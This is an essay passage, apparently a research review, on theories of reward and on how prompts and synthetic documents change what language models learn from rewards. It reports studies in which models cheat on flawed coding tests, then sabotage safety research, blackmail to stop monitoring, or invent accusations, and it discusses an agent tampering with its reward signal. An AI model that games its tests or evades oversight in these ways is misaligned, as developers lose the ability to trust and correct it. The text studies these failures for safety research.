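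They do for a chess program, but the disagreement isn't only verbal. Cohen assumes a learner that observes the signal and treats it as evidence about its goal. A language model trained with GRPO doesn't observe its scores, so his argument doesn't apply directly to those scores. It might apply to things the model does observe, such as a user typing "perfect, that's great". Cohen uses that example, and says that an assistant that took such praise as its only sign of success might look for ways to produce the words without helping anyone.

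### Innate signals and acquired goals

Engineers can say which number in their program is the reward, but for people and animals, theorists first have to decide what counts as reward. De Font-Reaulx calls the most conservative answer nativism, the view that reward is a signal that certain events trigger innately, above all food, sex and bodily harm. Everything else, such as a $20 note, gets its value from the innate rewards it predicts. This fits temporal-difference learning well, since a sound that comes before cheese can gain value for a mouse even if the mouse has no beliefs about what the cheese means. Under nativism, reward depends on the learner's body, not on how the learner interprets the signal.

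He objects that nativism turns love and science into roundabout ways of getting sugar and avoiding injury. Nativism also seems to imply that the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces the signal. He says that people regard such behaviour as a sickness, citing compulsive phone scrolling, and that they can resist it on reflection.

This seems a good objection to the claim that innate signals are what people pursue, but a weaker one to the claim that they are what people learn from. A nativist could borrow Turner's reasoning about the robot to argue that innate signals shape a person's aims without being among them. A woman who has learned to value her friends through years of meals and company judges the button by her current values, and by those values pressing it is a bad way to spend her life.

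Nativists can also explain how something as unlike sugar as a football team becomes rewarding in itself. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, calls this process attachment. A boy innately enjoys displays of athleticism and the company of his father and friends. He gets both while watching the Detroit Lions, and eventually the team itself becomes a source of reward signals, not merely a predictor of his father's company. The boy's innate enjoyments give him a basis for forming attachments, and in another city he would have become attached to something else. *On the origin of the reward function* distinguishes means, which are useful for getting something else, from ends, which are valuable in themselves, and addresses how people learn new ends.

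The goal-based view, which de Font-Reaulx attributes to Juechems and Summerfield among others, holds that reward is the satisfaction of whatever a person wants for its own sake, including goals acquired late in life, such as proving a theorem. One advantage is that it can explain why the same outcome is rewarding on one occasion and disappointing on another. Molinaro and Collins (2023) observe in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* that getting $1 feels much better when the possibilities were $0 and $1 than when they were $1 and $10.

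The usual explanation for why a dollar's value depends on the alternatives is that people rescale outcomes to the range on offer. A dollar is then worth (1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1 when the other possible outcome is $0, and (1 − 1)/(10 − 1) = 0 when it is $10. Molinaro and Collins propose that the goals people set themselves may explain the difference instead. Someone who aims for the best available outcome succeeds by getting the dollar in the first case and fails in the second. The two explanations would differ for an outcome of $5.50 when $1 and $10 were also possible. Rescaling values it at 0.5, while someone whose goal was the $10 has failed.

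An outcome with no value of its own can become rewarding because someone has made it a goal. The queen of spades, for example, is a good card to get in some games and a bad one in Hearts. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* reports experiments on learning from arbitrary goals. It concludes that people came to value such outcomes automatically only when the goals stayed the same and were simple enough to hold in mind, as in a condition of the first experiment with a single "goal pair". Otherwise they had to work out each time whether the outcome was good. An arbitrary goal can therefore supply a reward signal, but using it takes some effort that a reward like sugar presumably doesn't require.

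Of the three views, the view that reward is evidence most obviously makes reward depend on how the learner interprets it. Two players with the same cards, desires and update rule will learn different things from a queen of spades if only one of them thinks the game is Hearts, where taking that card is penalized. A trainer who knows only which signal she gave therefore can't tell whether she has rewarded the learner.

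De Font-Reaulx has two objections. One is that a hunger for calories and a wish to prove Goldbach's conjecture work so differently that it is odd to give them the same role. The other, which seems more serious, is a regress. If people learn their goals, and learning requires a goal, then an earlier goal must have guided that learning, and so on. In an experiment the instructions supply the goal, but the regress continues because the participant must already want to cooperate or be paid. At some point the account probably needs something innate, and then it begins to resemble Sripada's.

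### Desire as what makes a reward

Both views assume that desire and reward are separate things that a theory has to connect. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder instead defines desire in terms of reward. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), which Sripada lists among the defences of the idea that people are reinforcement learners, he holds that to desire something is to constitute it as a reward. Roughly, a father wants his daughter home safely if the thought that she is home tends to drive the signal he learns from. He needn't think about reward, and he may act on the desire very rarely.

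On this account, either sugar or a theorem can be a reward for a mind that responds to it in the right way. Reward also depends on what the learner represents. If the father hears a key in the door and wrongly believes that his daughter is back, the belief can drive the signal even though she is still out. He has to represent her return, but he doesn't have to represent the signal as a message from anybody. A dog could presumably represent the arrival of its dinner in the same way.

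One objection is that the theory ties wanting too closely to learning. Imagine a creature that had never been able to learn from reward, but that looked for its mate when she was missing and was visibly glad when she returned. Most people would say that it wanted her back, but under Schroeder's definition it had no desires at all. A defender can reply that no real animal is like this, and that the imagined one only seems to have desires because it behaves like animals that do. That may be right about animals, but the reply is less convincing for machines, because an engineer can freeze a program's weights and leave it searching for things as before.

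### Reward signals as evidence of value

De Font-Reaulx proposes a view he calls evidentialism, in which innate reward signals teach the mind, but the mind pursues something else, which he calls basic value. The mind can't observe basic value directly, so it estimates it using reward signals as evidence, much as it uses signals from the retina to estimate how far away a tree is. It isn't trying to produce reward signals, just as the visual system isn't trying to produce retinal signals.

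Suppose an animal finds a new berry, and thinks it equally likely to be good (basic value 1) or worthless (0). Good berries taste sweet nine times in ten, and worthless ones two times in ten. If this one tastes sweet, the probability that it is good rises to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82 per cent

so the estimated value rises from 0.5 to 0.82. Now suppose a person in the same position learns that somebody had dipped the berry in syrup. It would have tasted sweet either way, so the estimate goes back to 0.5. The sweetness was just as strong, but it no longer counts as evidence. A standard learner that took the taste itself as its reward would have no reason to revise anything.

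De Font-Reaulx thinks this explains why people don't want the button. A manufactured signal is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and a mind that knows its source can discount it. The same idea also explains how reflection can change desire directly. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even before taking a bite.

In the berry example, reward depends on the learner's interpretation in a strong sense, because what the person learns from the sweetness depends on where they believe it came from. But de Font-Reaulx also shows that a learner doesn't need such a belief. If the reward signal equals basic value on average, ordinary temporal-difference learning will arrive at the right values in simple settings, without using probabilities or any concept of evidence. The learner then has only an update rule, and only the theorist interprets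 the reward as evidence. Such a learner can't discount sweetness that came from syrup, and if its signals are systematically misleading, as when sugar stands in for healthy food, its estimates will stay wrong.

The main difficulty is saying what basic value is. Evidence has to be evidence of something, and an estimate can mislead only if there is a fact that it gets wrong. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the quantity that controls motivation, and says that this doesn't commit him to real values in the world. In his example, Kurt pursues holiness, and a psychologist can explain everything Kurt does even if nothing is holy. But this doesn't explain what would make one of Kurt's estimates of holiness better than another, and without that, a signal can't be called misleading. De Font-Reaulx treats this as a further question. In his dissertation, *The Pursuit of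 Value*, he suggests that evolution has plausibly tuned people to interpret such signals in ways that steer them towards what is good for them.

Sripada raises a related problem for the idea that a learner could correct its aims as it corrects its beliefs. With enough evidence, people who start with different opinions about a coin will come to agree. Sripada argues that this is no reason to expect learners with different reward functions to converge on the right aims, because the opinions correspond to a learner's value estimates, which change with experience. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which the opinions count as better or worse, and no amount of coin-tossing changes that standard. An evidentialist can say that reward signals aren't the standard, but the learner still needs one and can't have learned it from the signals alone.

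De Font-Reaulx also claims that a rational agent of his kind wouldn't tamper with its own reward, because that would mean deliberately producing misleading evidence about its own goal. Cohen's agent in front of the magic box casts doubt on this, since it too treats reward as evidence about its goal, yet it ends up holding a card in front of the camera. The difference is that Cohen's agent takes seriously the possibility that its goal is the signal itself, in which case the card isn't misleading. De Font-Reaulx's agent is safe only if it starts out nearly certain that its goal is something beyond the signal. If it gives even a one in ten chance that the signal is its goal, and has a thousand steps ahead of it, the calculation about the card applies to it too.

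## Telling a language model what its rewards mean

The dispute over whether language models perceive their rewards is mostly about scores that go only to the update rule. A trainer can also leave the weights unchanged and write the score into the model's context, the text it uses to produce an answer. The model then processes the score like any other text, and could interpret it, misinterpret it or ignore it.

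A trainer can tell a language model about its rewards even if she sends the scores only to the update rule. She can add a sentence to the prompt about the behaviour she is going to reward, much as the day-care centres in Haifa put up a notice about the fine. If that sentence changes what the model learns from the same rewards, she can't predict their effect from the scores alone.

### Scores that the model reads

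Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave a model a task, scored its answer, and then gave it the task again with all its earlier answers and their scores. They wrote "Reward" before each score to indicate what the number meant. They also told the model either to try something new or to build on its best-scoring answers. In one task, GPT-4.1 had to combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Its answers improved as the record grew, and it did worse when the rewards were left out. Song and colleagues conclude that the model was doing a kind of reinforcement learning with its weights fixed.

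A model might also improve just by seeing its earlier attempts. To separate this effect from that of the scores, an experimenter can keep the attempts and change the scores. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) compares true scores, random scores, no scores, and flipped scores, where 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 0.2. A model that relied on the scores should do badly with the flipped ones, because its worst attempts would have the highest scores. The models did better with a record of attempts than without one, but changing the scores made little difference.

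*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) reports nearly the opposite. Llama and Qwen models improved considerably by learning from their own predictions and rewards, but hardly at all when the experimenters removed or inverted the rewards. However, the simplest method worked only when the experimenters showed the model just the answers that had earned a reward. Because the rewards had already determined which examples the model saw, it could have learned by copying them without using the scores. A more elaborate method kept some of its benefit when the examples included failures, which is better evidence that the models used the scores themselves.

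Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. If a model has to choose one of several labels, it can learn little about which label is right from an earlier choice without a score. But an earlier attempt at a longer problem may contain useful steps even if it failed.

In *TR-ICRL*, Jiang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B answer questions similar to the one it would be tested on, and told it in words whether each answer was right. On mathematics problems, its accuracy stayed between 70 and 71.5 per cent with real verdicts and was generally below 69 per cent with spurious ones. It was still more accurate with spurious verdicts than with none.

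The "real" verdicts were also estimates, because Jiang and colleagues had no answer key and treated the model's most common answer as correct. On a hard set of competition problems, that answer was right only 16.6 per cent of the time, yet 71.7 per cent of the verdicts were right. For example, if the true answer is 12 and the most common answer is 15, an attempt that answers 20 is still correctly marked wrong. Jiang and colleagues think spurious verdicts help on hard problems for a similar reason, since a model that is nearly always wrong can benefit from being told so. Their message after a wrong answer also told the model to find its mistake, so it may have worked partly as an instruction.

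Models can therefore use a score they read, but an improvement in their answers doesn't show that they did.

### Asking for the behaviour you don't want

Even when the scores go only to the update rule, the trainer can change the context in which the rewarded behaviour occurs. Suppose a developer's training data teaches a model both a useful behaviour and an unwanted one. In a technique called inoculation prompting, she adds to the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, trains the model as usual, and removes the instruction before anyone uses the model. She hopes the model will have learned to produce the unwanted behaviour only when asked.

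Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this by training GPT-4.1 on simple mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The trained model then used both Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. They trained another copy on the same examples, each preceded by "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without that sentence, this copy answered unrelated questions in English, though still often in capitals. When the sentence used in training asked for capitals instead, the model learned to speak Spanish and almost never used capitals.

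This was supervised training, in which the model learns to copy answers and receives no reward. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising. When a model learns to copy a word, the push towards that word is 1 minus the probability the model already gave it. If the model would ordinarily begin an answer in Spanish 1 per cent of the time, the push towards Spanish is 0.99. If the instruction raises that probability to 95 per cent, the push falls to 0.05, so training does little to make the model answer in Spanish more often in general. The capital letters are still surprising, so the model learns to use them.

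Inoculation might work in reinforcement learning too, because a reward also has little effect on the probability of a token that the model was almost certain to produce. Tan and colleagues did not test it there.

### Models trained to cheat on tests

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested it in 2025. Models that learned to cheat in coding exercises also began to behave badly in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging safety research. Researchers call this spread from a narrow lesson "emergent misalignment". A training prompt that presented the cheating as acceptable largely prevented the spread.

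A developer can use such a prompt only in training that she controls. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, therefore asked whether she could give a model the same view beforehand and have it persist into later training. They used Llama-3.3-70B and 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. A correct program would fail these tests, so the model could earn the reward only by passing them without solving the problem. The prompt described exploitable weaknesses in the tests.

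They trained the model with GRPO, in some runs using only the prompt about the weaknesses and in others adding one of two inoculating passages. In one passage, they told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. In the other, they asked it to cheat whenever it could, because this would help the developers find flaws, and called cheating "helpful, aligned behavior in this case". As a control, they trained models on a repaired version of the exercises in which cheating didn't work.

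For the remaining runs, they first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents, totaling roughly 200 million tokens, and an equal amount of ordinary text mixed in. The documents described a world in which people had come to see cheating by AI systems as a useful way to find and fix faulty tests. One was a magazine article dated 2035 about how opinion in the field had changed. The model then went through the same reinforcement learning as in the other runs, without an inoculating prompt.

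Jose and Stastny scored each model's misalignment as the average of ten measures. Eight came from conversations in which another AI system tried to draw out bad behaviour, such as deceiving a user. In the ninth, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would monitor it. In the tenth, it could advance its own position by inventing a legal violation by a human colleague.

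Without an inoculating prompt or the documents, models became more misaligned when they learned to cheat, but not otherwise. The inoculating prompts kept misalignment scores close to those of models that had never cheated. The documents didn't help. Runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, whereas cheating models given neither the documents nor an inoculating prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

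### How strong the result is

Jose and Stastny report p = 0.008 for that comparison, based on four runs with the documents and five without. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and only one of these puts the four highest scores in the group of four. If the documents made no difference, that would happen by chance once in 126 times, or about 0.008. This is the smallest p-value the test could give, however large the gap in scores. The result is good evidence that the documents raised the score in this set-up, but it doesn't show how much they would raise it in another model.

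The documents had also changed the model before it earned any rewards. Its rate of misbehaviour in the monitoring scenario went from about 0 to about 0.9, which adds roughly 0.09 to an average of ten measures. Critics have called the kind of scenario this test uses unrealistic, and Jose and Stastny aren't sure why the documents had such a large effect on it. Without that test, the averages were:

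| | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

A model that had the documents but trained on the repaired exercises reached only 0.334, which suggests that learning to cheat accounted for most of the increase. So most of the difference after training didn't come from the model's worse starting point. The table also shows that cheating had little effect on this measure for the model without the documents.

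The model learned to cheat sooner after reading the documents, but this probably doesn't explain its higher score. All the cheating models ended up cheating nearly every time, and GRPO stops changing a model whose answers all earn the same reward, so an early start adds little training.

The experiment used only one model and one set of exercises, and the prompt may not help in other settings. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting when they tried to reproduce Anthropic's work with openly available models. Those models had shown fairly little and inconsistent misalignment after learning to cheat, so there was less for a prompt to prevent.

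### What the model said about cheating

The result is notable because the documents did lead the model to endorse the new view in Jose and Stastny's tests. It spoke more favourably of cheating than the original Llama did, and approved more of the cheating answers it would be trained on, whether they were presented as its own or as another model's. It also expressed beliefs from the documents more often than the original, even after a warning that it had just been trained on something false, and after another model had argued against it for four turns.

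Some of these tests were fairly easy to pass. Several asked about invented facts, such as whether a professional body had published a certain standard, which the original model had no way of knowing. A model could also believe that the standard exists without thinking that cheating is fine. The questions about the model's own cheating are more relevant, and its answers to those also moved in the intended direction.

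The documents may also have been a poor match for the exercises. The magazine article praises systems that find loopholes and tell their developers about them, in contrast to systems that exploit loopholes silently. In the exercises, the model earned its reward for passing the tests, whether or not it told anyone about the flaw. A model that had taken the article seriously might therefore still have thought that exploiting the flaw silently was wrong. The trained model's approval of the cheating answers counts against this explanation, but documents about the specific cheats in the exercises would have been a better test.

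### Why the prompt worked and the documents did not

One possible explanation is that what a model learns from a reward depends on how it interprets the rewarded act. A model rewarded for cheating without permission may learn to be dishonest in general, but if it was invited to cheat, the same reward may teach it only to do as it is asked.

Tan and colleagues found some evidence from supervised training that the meaning of the prompt matters. Training a model to write insecure code made it give harmful answers on other subjects. A prompt stating that its code often contained a subtle error reduced this effect, but a closely matched prompt that didn't mention errors did not. However, "You are a malicious, evil assistant" worked as well, though it hardly presents the behaviour as acceptable. So the prompt doesn't have to permit the behaviour, at least in supervised training. It may only need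 to make the behaviour likely, in which case the model doesn't need to judge whether the behaviour is right.

Another explanation is that the prompt acts as a cue. It is present throughout training and absent afterwards, so the model may learn to behave badly only when it sees the prompt. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, examined seven supervised set-ups and concluded that this accounts for part of the effect in at least some of them. In several, repeating an irrelevant sentence throughout training, such as a fact about Venus, also weakened some of what the model had learned. When they used many differently worded inoculation prompts instead of one fixed prompt, the wanted behaviour often came back, but so did some of the unwanted behaviour. Most of their results came from single runs of fairly small models.

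A change of prompt can't by itself explain Jose and Stastny's result. The cheating models without an inoculating passage also trained with a long fixed prompt, which described weaknesses in the tests, and they still became more misaligned when tested in other situations. But a passage that names the behaviour may be a stronger cue than a list of weaknesses. Tan and colleagues also found that certain prompts could still bring out the misalignment in inoculated models, which suggests that some of it remained.

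The cue explanation accounts for the failure of the documents. A developer can delete a prompt after training, but whatever the documents taught stays in the model. If the model has learned to treat cheating as acceptable both during training and afterwards, that lesson doesn't mark training as a special case. The prompt and the documents therefore differed in more than how deeply the model absorbed the message.

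Jose and Stastny favour a third explanation, that older associations outweigh the belief the model states. In its original training on hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, the model presumably learned to connect cheating with other bad behaviour. Two hundred million tokens of invented documents may change what it says about cheating without breaking that connection.

They supported this with another set of about 19,000 documents, which claimed that AI systems that cheat tend to be consequentialists, meaning that they judge actions by their results. The original model doesn't seem to have strongly associated cheating with consequentialism, since training it to cheat did not noticeably change how often it gave consequentialist answers to moral questions. Reading the new documents alone didn't raise the rate much either. But when a model had read the documents and then learned to cheat,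 it gave such answers substantially more often. The training never rewarded moral opinions. The documents changed what else the model learned from being rewarded for cheating.

This control shows that documents can affect later learning. It doesn't show that the strength of the old association made the difference, because the first set of documents was meant to make a new trait appear and the second to stop an existing trait from spreading. Stronger old associations would also explain why the second set failed to help, but not why it made things worse. Jose and Stastny suggest that these documents may have strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment. That could happen if a document arguing that the two are unrelated still teaches the model to associate them.

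An experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests that documents and prompts might work better together. They taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice uses capitals, and then trained it on answers that were both Spanish and capitalised. The prompt "You are Bob" inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as the plain instruction did, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect against capitals. Earlier training can therefore supply the association that makes a prompt work, though not reliably. The same seems true of the cheating models. After training on the documents, inoculation prompting still helped overall, but the prompt about passing the grading script became unreliable, even though the documents supported its message.

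These explanations can all be partly right. There is fairly good evidence that words given to a model can change what the same reward teaches. This is weaker evidence that the model interprets its reward, because the prompts could have worked just by changing how likely the model was to cheat, or by giving it a cue. The experiments with random rewards showed that a difference in probabilities can be enough to change what the same scores teach.

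### What a developer can check

To check whether an inoculating prompt has worked, a developer can remove it and test the model on tasks unlike those used in training. She should also test the model with other prompts, including some that resemble the one she removed, because they may still trigger the unwanted behaviour. Training another copy with an irrelevant sentence of similar length would show how much of the effect comes from having a fixed cue. Training a copy with many rewordings of the inoculating prompt is also informative, though if the unwanted behaviour returns, she won't know whether she has removed a cue or weakened the instruction.

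The wording of a prompt can matter a good deal. Tan and colleagues found that prompts mentioning "malice" worked better against emergent misalignment than prompts that mentioned only being "evil". A developer may need to retest a prompt that worked on one model before using it on another, or on the same model after further training. The developer also needs several complete training runs, because questioning one trained model thousands of times scores that model precisely but doesn't show how much another run would differ.

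If a researcher puts rewards in the context, she can randomise or flip them while keeping the earlier attempts the same. If the model's answers are still just as good, it probably wasn't relying on the rewards.

Repairing the tests, where she can, is safer than explaining the cheating to the model, because a model can't learn from rewards it never gets. But she may not know about every weakness. An inoculating prompt can also make a model learn to cheat sooner, and it can't protect the model from training that someone else does later. These are good reasons to keep looking for a way to prepare a model in advance. Jose and Stastny accept that larger-scale training, or training with better documents, might succeed where theirs failed.

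The developer could also ask the model what it thinks of the behaviour she is about to reward. This is easy, but if she has just trained the model on thousands of documents that express an opinion, she should expect it to repeat that opinion. She also can't tell from its answer how the update will change its behaviour elsewhere. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the models that had learned to speak well of cheating became the most misaligned when they were rewarded for cheating.
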